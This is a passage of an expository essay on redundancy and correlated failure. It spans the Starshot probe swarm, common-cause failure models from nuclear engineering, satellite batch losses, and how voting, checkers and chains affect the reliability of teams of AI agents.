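The same is true of the probe's ability to stay edge-on. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, studied the gas that strikes the probe along with the dust. At 0.2 c the gas arrives from almost exactly straight ahead, so a rim raised by only 0.1 millimetres could shelter the whole face of a 10-centimetre disc.

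But the impacts also give the front of the probe an electric charge, and the interstellar magnetic field would make the charged probe rock back and forth about every half hour. Unless steadied, the probe would keep exposing its face, and the rim would be useless. Lubin and colleagues expect small thrusters to prevent this. A design fault in those thrusters would affect every chip, and each would meet about ten 1-micron grains, as in the face-on row of the table.

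Engineers could correct such a mistake if the first probes revealed it before the last ones left, but the schedule allows little time for that. At Starshot's baseline of one launch every nine minutes, the whole fleet would leave in about six days. Eubanks and colleagues showed in 2023 that a swarm could also form from one launch a day for a year, with regular laser signals from Earth letting controllers track how many probes were still working. Even then, the first probe would have covered less than 5% of the route by the time the last one left. A scout sent decades ahead would be more informative. It could also examine the dust around Alpha Centauri, which every probe would have to cross and which astronomers know little about.

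### Why hundreds have to arrive

Eubanks and colleagues want hundreds of probes because they plan to use them together, first as a net and then as a transmitter. If Starshot needed only one probe to survive, 20 would be plenty even with 70% losses.

The net is for finding the planet. When the probes arrive, the last observations used to aim them will be about 25 years out of date. At present, uncertainty in the star's motion across the sky would by itself put the aim off by about 260,000 kilometres, and astronomers know the planet's orbit even less well. The 2026 plan assumes much better measurements before launch, then spreads the main swarm of 270 probes over a disc 100,000 kilometres wide. (The other 30 survivors go to look at two more planets, one of them still unconfirmed.)

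Neighboring probes in the disc are about 6,100 kilometres apart, less than half the assumed width of Proxima b. Some should therefore pass close to the planet on each side and observe both its day side and its night side. This is the "coverage" in the project's phrase "redundancy and coverage". Ten survivors spread over the same disc would be about 32,000 kilometres apart, twice the planet's width, so perhaps none would pass close to it.

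However, adding probes is a poor way to make up for inaccurate aim. Covering an error of 260,000 kilometres in every direction at the same spacing would take 27 times as many surviving probes, or about 7,300. Without the better measurements, the whole swarm could miss even if every probe survived.

Sending the data home also requires many probes. Each probe has a nuclear battery that supplies a few thousandths of a watt. The probe stores this energy and releases it in very short laser pulses. In the plan, all 270 send the same message and time their pulses to reach Earth within a billionth of a second of one another. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the swarm must track its members' positions to within about that distance across 100,000 kilometres.

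If the probes can combine their pulses, each combined pulse would deliver an average of 3.2 photons, or particles of light, to receivers with a total area of one square kilometre. A lone probe would deliver an average of one photon every 84 pulses, while stray light could add as much as one photon in each time slot. The full swarm could send about 900 bits a second, or 3.4 gigabytes in a year. If combining the pulses failed, the probes could transmit separately, but they would send less data, and many would send the same data.

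So the required number of survivors depends on how much data the mission must return. Benford gives Starshot's own goal as 100 kilobytes, about 34,000 times less than the swarm would send in a year. A mission with that goal could probably use far fewer probes. It would also avoid having to separate the signals of several probes transmitting at once, which Benford considers very challenging.

The mission wouldn't fail just because fewer than 300 probes survived. With 290, the pictures would arrive slightly more slowly and the gaps in the net would be a little wider. An operator with this kind of job can plan on the average number of survivors, without the 160 spare probes that a strict minimum of 300 would require. If each of 1,000 probes independently had a 70% chance of being lost, between about 270 and 330 would survive in 95% of cases, so luck alone would rarely change the amount of data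 by more than a tenth.

### The 70% assumption

The loss rate is much less certain than that narrow range suggests. Eubanks and colleagues assume a 70% loss, which covers failed launches, losses on the voyage and during the encounter, and probes that the swarm gives up on purpose. That figure is far above the 1% chance of a 1-micron hit on a small chip, and it doesn't come from a calculation of dust damage. The communications estimate in the 2023 study already used 300 probes, so 70% may just be the loss rate that reduces a round thousand to 300.

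Starshot would deliberately sacrifice some probes to send data and film the approach, which a mission with a single car-sized spacecraft could not do. To send data to Earth at a high rate, a probe has to turn its broad face into the thin gas between the stars, which slows it down. After a day of this, it is falling behind by about 30,000 kilometres a day and is effectively lost unless the whole swarm slows down to match. Three more probes would turn their cameras forward a week before arrival to film the approach. They would drop some 700,000 kilometres behind, perhaps with ruined optics, and relay their pictures through the others.

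If the true loss rate were 50%, the main swarm would have 450 probes instead of 270. At 90%, it would have 90, and the planned data rate would fall by at least two thirds. The drop could be steeper, because the signal from each pulse would then be about as strong as the stray light. Sending more probes could make up for this, as long as the extra losses were independent. Eubanks and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a faster launch schedule might allow swarms of 10,000 to 100,000.

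The plan also allows for the loss of the whole swarm at once. The main swarm is to stay edge-on through the Proxima system and start sending its data about 17 minutes after passing the planet, when it is well clear of the star's inner region. A few probes would instead collect a "contingency sample" and transmit it during the passage, in case dust or something else destroys the swarm. At the swarm's rate per probe, ten of them transmitting for the full 17 minutes would return about 4 kilobytes, or roughly two pages of text.

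## How does a shared cause of failure change the number needed?

A shared cause of failure, such as erosion that wears through every Starshot probe's shield, limits how safe a fleet can become, no matter how many units it has. Nuclear engineers met this problem decades ago and developed many of the standard methods for calculating the limit.

A nuclear plant has several pumps to do the same cooling job because any one of them might fail. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served many safety systems, disabling equipment that was not supposed to fail together. Zio (2025) gives the fire as an example of a common-cause failure in a lecture on dependent failures. He distinguishes it from a cascade, such as the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, in which units share a load and the failure of one puts more strain on the rest. Both kinds can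 defeat redundancy, and an analysis that leaves them out can grossly underestimate the risk.

### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, proposed a simple way to include shared causes in 1975. His beta-factor model splits each unit's loss probability p into two parts. A fraction β, the shared fraction, comes from causes that destroy every unit together. The rest comes from causes that strike each unit independently. The shared event therefore has probability βp, and each unit also has a chance of (1 − β)p of failing by itself. When p is small, the chance of losing all n units is very nearly

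βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Adding units shrinks the second term toward zero and leaves the first as it was. If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001:

| Units sent | Chance of losing all, independent failures | Chance of losing all, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The second unit still makes total loss about nine times less likely. The third lowers the risk by only 7%, and all later units together lower it by less than a tenth of a percent. An operator who wants a one-in-a-million chance of total loss needs three units if failures are independent. With β at 0.1, no number of units is enough, and the operator can reach the target only by making the shared event a thousand times rarer.

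The number needed barely changes until the shared cause uses up all the risk that the operator can accept. If that risk is q, the independent losses may contribute only what remains after subtracting βp, so the fleet needs

n ≥ ln(q − βp) / ln[(1 − β)p]

Suppose p is 0.1 and q is 0.001. With no shared cause, the operator needs three units. With a β of 0.005 the operator needs four, and with a β of 0.0099, five. At 0.01 no number of units is enough, because the shared event alone has a probability of 0.001, which equals q. It therefore makes sense to compare βp with q before calculating n.

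The same limit applies to jobs that need many survivors. If a shared event destroys the whole fleet with probability βp, no fleet can succeed with probability above 1 − βp, whether the job needs one survivor or 300.

### Shared fractions from plant records

Analysts without good data often start with a β of 0.1. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) suggests that value for a first pass to find which shared failures deserve closer study. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) calls it "presumably conservative", meaning that it probably overstates the risk.

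Plant records mostly support that description. The NRC guide lists 2,654 actual or potential failures at American plants from 1972 through 1981, of which 113, or about 4%, had a common cause. The share was about 3% for diesel generators and 15% for the circuit breakers that shut down a reactor.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give more recent estimates. For equipment installed in pairs, they estimate what share of failure events disable both units through a shared cause:

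| Equipment and period | Share of failure events that disable both units |
|---|---|
| All types, 1991–2005 | 4% |
| All types, 1997–2015 | 2% |
| Motor-driven pumps that fail to start, 2006–2020 | 1.1% |
| Strainers for service water, clogged by environmental stress, 2006–2020 | 8.5% |
| Travelling screens, clogged by extreme environmental stress, 2006–2020 | 15% |

β, the shared fraction of each unit's loss probability, can be up to about twice as large as these percentages, because a shared failure counts as one event but disables two units. Even so, a β of 0.1 is too high for most of this equipment, though it is too low for the travelling screens, moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's water intakes. Neighboring screens stand in the same water, so a surge of debris can clog them all.

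The shared fraction also depends on how people run the equipment. Ma and Kvarfordt count an average of 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 through 2001 and about three a year from 2017 through 2020. The most common defense identified in the records was a change to maintenance.

Some of these changes only require a different schedule. NRC describes a plant that services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If a mechanic makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before anyone repeats it on the third. A plant that services all three on the same day could disable them all before testing any.

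Making units less alike is another defense. The IAEA distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which makes several units vulnerable to that cause, such as a common design, location or maintenance crew. A steam leak might ruin a pump with a poorly sealed control cabinet. It ruins several pumps only if their cabinets are all poorly sealed and exposed to the same damp air. Using different maintenance crews could make the pumps less likely to fail together, even if no crew were more careful and each pump failed as often as before.

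The NRC considers it a good approximation to treat redundant units of different types as independent, unless they contain identical parts. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) apply similar reasoning to control system software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, looking for features that could make redundant programs fail together.

### Shared causes that spare some units

A shared cause often doesn't destroy every unit, although in the beta-factor model it always does. Ma and Kvarfordt count 405 common-cause events from 1997 through 2020, and only 69 of them, about one in six, were complete failures of every unit in the group. In the others, some units survived, the equipment was only degraded, or the link between the failures was less certain.

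This matters more as the group gets larger. For eight motor-driven pumps, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate that about 1% of failures to start involve more than one pump, but only about 0.01% involve all eight. The NRC's guide therefore describes the beta-factor model as reasonably accurate for up to three or four units and too pessimistic beyond that. Another report for the NRC found that the model sometimes overstates the true probability by several orders of magnitude. A model meant for four pumps can't reliably estimate the chance of losing a thousand probes, though it correctly represents the danger of a cause that affects them all.

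### Correlation and the effective number

A more flexible approach starts with pairs of units. The pairwise correlation, written ρ, measures how much more often two units fail together than independence predicts. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always share the same fate. For two units that each have a loss probability p, the chance of losing both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, the chance that both units fail is 0.00109, about 11 times the figure for independent units. If one unit fails, the chance that the other fails too rises from 1% to about 11%.

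In a fleet of 1,000 such units, the average number of losses is 10 whatever the correlation. What changes is the spread around that average. The standard deviation of the number lost is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

This comes to about 3 losses if ρ is 0 and about 32 if ρ is 0.1. If failures are independent, the fleet would almost always lose between 1 and 20 units, but if they are correlated, it might lose none in most missions and a hundred in a bad one.

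Dividing n by the factor in square brackets gives the effective number, the number of independent units whose average result would vary as much as the fleet's does:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Units in the fleet | Effective number, ρ = 0.001 | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |

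The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the fleet. When ρ is 0.1, the fraction of units lost is as unpredictable in a fleet of 1,000 as it would be among ten independent units, and adding another 9,000 makes almost no difference. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be very hard to detect by watching a few pairs, halves the effective size of a fleet of 1,000.

Quality standards for single units don't account for shared causes of failure. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) addresses this problem for American nuclear weapons. Their reliability and safety limits applied to individual items and assumed independent failures. But weapons in an aging stockpile may deteriorate in the same way, so Darby extended the limits to cover common-cause failure.

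### When nobody knows p

Uncertainty about p has the same effect as a shared cause, even if nothing physical connects the units. Suppose an operator thinks p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, depending on how much dust lies along the route. If p were known to be 0.7, the average of the two, the chance of losing all 20 units would be 0.08%. With p uncertain, the chance is the average of 0.6²⁰ and 0.8²⁰, or 0.58%, about seven times as high. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the route is dusty.

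From the operator's point of view, the failures are correlated, because the loss of one probe is evidence that the route is dusty and that the other probes are therefore in more danger than they seemed.

The beta-binomial model extends this from two possible values of p to a range. It describes the uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and treats the units as independent once p is fixed. The correlation between units, ρ, is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p. With m = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of p is about 0.14, and p has about a 6% chance of being above 0.9.

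The chance of losing all the units is then a product with one fraction for each:

(6.3 / 9) × (7.3 / 10) × (8.3 / 11) × …

The 9 is 1/ρ − 1, and 6.3 is 70% of it. The first unit has a 70% chance of being lost. If it is lost, the second has a 73% chance, and if both are lost, the third has a 75% chance. After 19 losses in a row, the twentieth has a 90% chance, because by then p is probably very high. Multiplying all 20 chances gives a 2.7% chance of losing all 20 units, more than 30 times the figure for a known p.

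| Goal | Units needed if p is known to be 0.7 | Units needed if p averages 0.7 and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% chance of one survivor | 20 | about 85 |
| One-in-a-million chance of total loss | 39 | about 1,180 |
| 99.9% chance of 300 survivors | about 1,160 | about 16,000 |

For an operator who needs one survivor, the extra units guard mainly against the small chance that p is far worse than expected. With a shared cause of failure, making total loss a thousand times less likely takes about 14 times as many units, rather than the twice as many needed when failures are independent.

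Testing can replace many of these units. Suppose the operator first tries 90 units under the real conditions and loses 63 of them. The average estimate of p is still 0.7, but ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Getting one survivor then takes 22 units instead of 85, and getting 300 takes about 1,800 instead of 16,000. The tests use more units than they save on the smaller job, but far fewer than they save on the larger one. Starshot can't do this quickly, because a test under the real conditions would take decades.

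### Why the correlation isn't enough

The effective number describes how much losses vary, but it gives the wrong chance of total loss. If 1,000 correlated units behaved like ten independent ones, each with a failure probability p of 0.01, the chance of losing them all would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, but in the beta-factor model it is 1 in 1,000.

Fleets with the same p and the same average correlation can face very different dangers. In one fleet of 1,000, a rare event can destroy every unit, as in the beta-factor model with a β of 0.1. In another, p is uncertain, as in the beta-binomial model. A third has ten batches of 100, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost as a whole. All three fleets have a p of 0.01, an average ρ of about 0.1, a standard deviation of about 32 losses and an effective number of about ten.

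| Fleet of 1,000, p = 0.01 | Chance of losing 100 or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent units | practically zero | practically zero |
| One event that destroys everything | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Uncertain p | about 3% | about 1 in 10²³ |
| Ten batches | about 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The fleet in batches is about a hundred times more likely to lose 100 units than the fleet that faces a single catastrophe, but it has almost no chance of losing every unit. It is therefore safer if the operator needs only one survivor, but not if the operator needs 950.

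The correlation doesn't distinguish these fleets because it describes only pairs of units. No amount of data on pairs would show whether the beta-factor or the beta-binomial model is right. For a fleet of two, both models give nearly the same chance of total loss, about 1 in 920. For three units, the chance is 1 in 1,000 in the beta-factor model and 1 in 4,800 in the beta-binomial model. For ten, it is still 1 in 1,000 in the beta-factor model but 1 in 3.8 million in the beta-binomial model.

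The gap also affects the estimate of 85 units for a p of 0.7, which assumes that the correlation of 0.1 comes from uncertainty about p. If the correlation came instead from a single event with a 19% chance of destroying the fleet, even 85,000 units would leave a 19% chance of total loss.

To choose between the models, an operator needs to know how many units a shared event usually disables. The NRC's guide describes models that account for this number. The multiple Greek letter model keeps β, the chance that the cause of one unit's failure also disables at least one more, and adds γ, the chance that a cause shared by two units reaches a third, and so on. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at random, and each gives every unit a certain chance of failing.

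In the 1980s, ten teams from eight countries analyzed the same emergency water system at a German plant. They found that the choice of model mattered little if everyone interpreted the data the same way, and that differences in interpretation caused larger disagreements. But a plant has only a few pumps of each type, and the models diverge most in large fleets, where records of total loss are least likely to exist.

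### Two lost batches of satellites

Satellite fleets are a useful test because their operators launch many similar units and lose some of them in groups. On 3 February 2022, SpaceX launched 49 satellites for Starlink, its internet service, into an orbit that came within about 210 kilometers of the ground. A geomagnetic storm, caused by material from the Sun, heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand. SpaceX reported that drag on the satellites was up to 50% higher than on earlier launches. The company turned them edge-on to reduce the drag, but 38 of the 49 could not climb, fell back and burned up.

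Independent failures can't explain that result. If each satellite had a separate 5% chance of failing soon after launch, a loss this large would happen about once in 10³⁹ launches. The beta-factor model fits better because it allows for a shared event, but in that model the event would have destroyed all 49. The model with shocks fits best, because in it one storm can give each satellite a high chance of failing and still spare some.

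The storm also reached the nearly 2,000 other Starlink satellites in orbit, but they survived because most were far higher, at around 550 kilometers, where the air is hundreds of times thinner. In the IAEA's terms, the storm was the cause and the low altitude was the coupling factor, which only the new batch shared. SpaceX had chosen the low starting orbit so that any satellite that arrived broken would soon fall out of orbit instead of becoming debris. This precaution against single failures made the whole batch vulnerable to the storm, and SpaceX released later batches higher up.

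The company Planet photographs the Earth with satellites about the size of a shoebox. On 28 October 2014, an Antares rocket carrying 26 of them exploded seconds after leaving its launch pad in Virginia, destroying all its cargo. Within that batch, the losses fit the beta-factor model exactly, because no satellite could survive the explosion, however well Planet had built it.

The rest of the fleet survived because it wasn't on the rocket. Planet had sent up dozens of satellites on three launches earlier that year, and it had two replacements on a SpaceX rocket by January 2015. In June 2015 another SpaceX rocket broke up with eight more of Planet's satellites on board, and the rest of the fleet also kept working after that loss.

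Splitting a fleet between rockets doesn't reduce its average losses. Suppose a company has 100 satellites to send and one launch in 20 fails. It loses five satellites on average whether it uses one rocket or four. If it uses one rocket, it has a 5% chance of losing all 100. If it uses four independent rockets carrying 25 each, the chance of losing them all falls to about 1 in 160,000, but the chance of losing at least one batch rises to 19%. Splitting the fleet therefore helps a company that can keep working with 75 satellites, but hurts one that needs all 100.

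The four rockets' failures also have to be independent, which is less likely if the rockets are all the same model. Two of Planet's three earlier launches in 2014 had used Antares rockets, and both had succeeded. But after the explosion, Antares didn't fly again for almost two years. A company that relied only on Antares would have kept its satellites in orbit but couldn't have replaced them as they wore out.

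Both companies also had time to recover, because they knew about the loss within days and could build and launch more satellites while the rest of the fleet kept working. Starshot could also recover if the rocket carrying its mothership exploded, since the probes are cheap and the laser would still be on the ground. But if a fault appeared ten years into the flight, replacement probes would need more than 20 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

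## What does adding units buy when the units are AI agents?

Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, just as adding probes does. But the operator benefits only if something can pick out a successful agent's work from the rest.

Counting survivors is enough for probes but not for agents. An agent can stop working, as a dead probe does. It can also return a wrong answer that looks right, as one of von Neumann's elements can, or do something harmful that a spare agent may be unable to undo, such as deleting somebody's files.

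Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found both missing and misleading answers in one simple task. They had three models read saved copies of the European Chemicals Agency's web pages on nine substances and list the official hazard statements for each, such as a warning that a liquid is highly flammable. Three calls to Gemini-2.5-Flash failed to return an answer because of server errors, and its wrong answers were all empty lists. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, left out one statement each time it was wrong. A program can easily catch a missing reply, or an empty list if every substance has at least one hazard, but a list missing one statement looks complete.

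For agents, the loss probability p has to include wrong answers as well as missing ones, and its effect on the fleet depends on how the operator combines the agents' work.

### A checker, a vote or a chain

Suppose 25 agents attempt the same task and each independently has a 40% chance of getting it right, so p, the chance that an agent fails, is 0.6. If a perfect checker examines every answer, one correct answer is enough. The fleet's chance of success is then 1 − pⁿ, or 99.9997%. The same formula gives the chance that at least one probe survives. Lean is close to a perfect checker for proofs. A test suite is a weaker checker, because a program can pass every test and still have a bug.

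Many tasks have no such checker, so the operator takes a vote, which works only if the right answer is the most common one. If all the agents that go wrong make the same mistake, a vote of 25 is right only 15% of the time, and a vote of 101 only 2%. Adding agents makes the result worse because a larger vote is more likely to settle on the most common answer, which here is wrong. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets only about 10% of the votes, and 101 agents will almost always choose correctly.

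In a chain, each agent does one step and passes its result to the next, and the chain succeeds only if every step is right. If each of n steps fails with probability p, the chance of success is (1 − p)ⁿ, as for the train with ten tanks of chlorine. A chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable therefore succeeds only about 37% of the time.

With 25 independent agents, the three arrangements give:

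| Chance that one agent is right | Perfect checker | Majority vote between two answers | Chain of 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.9997% | 15% | 1 in 9 billion |
| 60% | almost 100% | 85% | 1 in 350,000 |
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 78% |

Raising each agent's accuracy from 40% to 60% makes a majority vote usually right instead of usually wrong, but it hardly matters to an operator who has a perfect checker.

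### What a vote leaves unused

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how far voting falls short of a perfect checker. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in teams of up to 30 copies. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time on average. At least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the problems, so a perfect checker would have raised the score by 20 points. Going from two voters to 30 raised the voting score by 0.3 points.

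The other question sets gave similar results:

| Question set | One agent is right | At least one of 30 is right | Gain from 30 voters instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 34.3% | 54.4% | 0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 1.0 points |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 29.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard (knowledge of many subjects) | 52.4% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |
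| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points |

Even the checker's 54.4% is far below what it would be if the agents failed independently. If every agent had a separate 34.3% chance of solving each problem, all 30 would fail on about one problem in 300,000. In fact, they all failed on 46% of the problems, because copies of a model tend to get the same ones wrong. The checker's score is 1 minus the average of pⁿ over all the problems, where p is an agent's chance of failing on a given problem and n is the number of agents. Adding copies can't raise the score above the share of problems that the model at least sometimes gets right.

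The vote does worse still because it picks each model's most common answer. To test this explanation, Fortuna and Bertalanič used up to 90 samples per question to estimate how often each model gave each answer, then simulated votes by drawing at random from those answers. The simulated scores differed from the real ones by only half a point on average. For one model, they also increased the randomness of the answers. The copies then included a correct answer more often, but the vote was no more accurate because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

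These models have 3 to 20 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The prompts also told them to answer before explaining, so most of them could not reason first. Two models reasoned first anyway, and voting with 30 agents raised their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other 11 models' scores changed by at most 1 point in either direction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which voting over reasoned answers added 17.9 points on GSM8K. Voting can therefore help more than it did for most of these 13 models, but it still fails on any question where the most common answer is wrong.

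Letting agents read one another's answers and revise their own had a much larger effect. After two rounds of revision, the scores of teams of five on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. But an agent with one teammate gained as much as an agent with 29, so the number of agents did not explain the gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of it came from the chance to reason before answering again.

Averaging is the natural alternative to voting when the answer is a number, but it helped little here. On rough estimates, such as how much of something a country uses in a year, the share of answers within a factor of ten of the truth rose from 31.6% for one agent to 33.4% for 30. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model's copies shared, which averaging can't remove.

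### When the vote itself can fail

Tunctürk and colleagues combined three different models instead of copies of one. Each model read each page ten times, for a total of 270 calls, and the vote kept every hazard statement that at least two models reported. No model made a mistake on the two substances with a single statement. On the seven with more, the results were:

| Reader | Wrong lists |
|---|---|
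| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Vote of all three | 1 of 70 |

The vote was far better than the weakest model, but an operator who had used GPT-5-mini alone would have had no wrong lists. Voting is most useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar with five different models. Their vote was right 83.2% of the time, well above the models' average of 61.0% but below the best model's 86.8%.

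The sample is too small to say much more. The two weaker models never failed together, whereas independent failures would have overlapped about three times. But all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others, so the lack of overlap could easily be luck. If each substance counts as one trial, the evidence is too weak to show a difference between the vote and the best model. The hazard statements are also public, so the models may have learned some of them in training instead of reading them from the page.

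The one wrong vote occurred because a server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them had left out a statement. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the voting step itself failed on 5% of tasks, the whole system would fail on 8% to 11%, hardly better than the 8% to 13% they estimate for Gemini alone. The voting step limits the system's reliability, as the final element does in von Neumann's networks.

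A program that only counts votes should rarely fail, but operators who want more than a count often ask another language model to judge the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a vote in four kinds of team built from small models. The judge's average score was slightly worse than the vote's in three of the four.

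Yang and colleagues got better results with a more careful method. They lined up the agents' reasoning step by step, found where it split, and had a model compare only the steps just after the split. They trained this model not to favor the more popular branch. The method scored about 3.2 points higher than the vote on average. When the majority was wrong and a minority right, it picked the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of harder competition problems. A good checker can therefore recover some of the correct answers that a vote discards, even if the checker is a fallible model.

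### A million steps without an error

If a fleet divides a long task into n steps, each with probability p of failing, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that failures are independent and never corrected. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this formula is too pessimistic about language models. Only a few words in a text, perhaps one in ten, depend on much of what came before. Mistakes also tend to cluster, and a model can correct earlier ones. Their argument is about words, but the same reasoning could apply to steps in a task.

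Uneven difficulty doesn't help by itself. If ten of 100 steps each have a 10% chance of error and the rest have none, the chance of success is 35%, slightly worse than the 37% for a uniform 1%. The argument works only if the number of hard steps grows more slowly than the task. With 20 hard steps in a chain of 1,000, the chance of success would be 12%, compared with 1 in 23,000 with a uniform 1%. Arbuzov and colleagues draw on other researchers' results and have not measured both the number of hard words and their error rate on a single task, so it is unclear how much more often real chains succeed than the simple formula predicts.

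Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues avoided the problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) by correcting mistakes at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of getting them all right.

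Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system polled agents on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, then passed that answer on. The solution took more than three million calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and had no errors.

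The formula shows why a lead of three was enough. In the worst case, every agent that goes wrong gives the same wrong answer. The chance that this answer is the first to lead by d votes is then

1 / (1 + [(1 − p) / p]ᵈ)

With p at 0.001 and d at 3, the chance of error is about one in a billion for each move, or 0.1% for the entire puzzle. A lead of two votes would have given only a 35% chance of a perfect solution. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes for the same reliability. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) points to the same combination of small steps and a vote on each one. Von Neumann's restoring stages did much the same for bundles of wires.

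Few jobs suit this method as well as the puzzle does. The prompt supplied a strategy, so the agents didn't have to discover one. Each step was tiny, and the position of the disks was all the next agent needed to know about the earlier steps. Two answers either matched exactly or didn't, so counting votes required no judgment.

The mistakes were also rare and nearly unrelated. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. The system discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens, since agents that wrote more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. This made two agents less likely to be wrong about the same move.

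Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. If the most common answer had been wrong on even one of the million moves, more votes would have made failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether agents could reliably carry out a known plan, and they leave open how many important problems can be broken into steps this simple.

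### Many cheap agents or one strong one

For a job that needs one success, the rule of choosing the units with the lowest c / |ln p| also applies to agents. Dong and Shigida derive it for language models in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), assuming independent attempts and a reliable checker. They tested three ways of spending up to $2 on each of 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that judges solutions automatically: repeatedly asking a model for a complete solution, running an agent with tools once for a long time, or doing three shorter agent runs.

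The repeated calls solved more problems than either kind of agent run at any budget. Agents sometimes spent all their money on small changes to an approach that could never work, while each new call started afresh. These problems were self-contained, though, whereas in a large software project a model usually has to open files and run tests before it can fix anything.

The rule also depends on knowing p for the task at hand. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) compares a small and a large model on real software issues. Applying the rule to its results shows how many small agents it would take to match one large one:

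| Difficulty | Solved by small model | Solved by large model | Small agents equal to one large agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% | 77% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 36% | 68% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 2% | 36% | 22 |

If the large model costs five times as much, small agents are the better buy for easy and medium issues but a poor one for hard issues. The last column assumes that every issue of a given difficulty is equally hard and that attempts are independent. If the small model can solve only a few of the hard issues, even a thousand copies would not match the large model. *Timeout Cascades* recommends trying the small model first and switching to the large one if the small one runs out of time, which reduced computing costs without sacrificing accuracy.

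*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared cheap and expensive agents on long tasks, such as speeding up programs and writing proofs in Lean. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted. The cheap agents used a model with 27 billion parameters and worked in teams of ten, sharing notes on a forum. A team cost about as much as one or two of the expensive agents, which ran GPT-5.6-sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models earlier in 2026. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the teams got a better result than those agents on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them.

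The teams caught up partly because their scores varied more. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. GPT-5.6-sol scored well every time, so its standard deviation was small and running it again added little. On a task to complete proofs in Lean, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of small agents. But at equal cost, the best of eight teams scored 52.0 out of 100, while the best of five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9.

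Many cheap agents working alone would not have achieved this. On the same Lean task, the best of 100 separate small agents scored 19.0, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. Across all 12 tasks in the study, 50 separate agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did.

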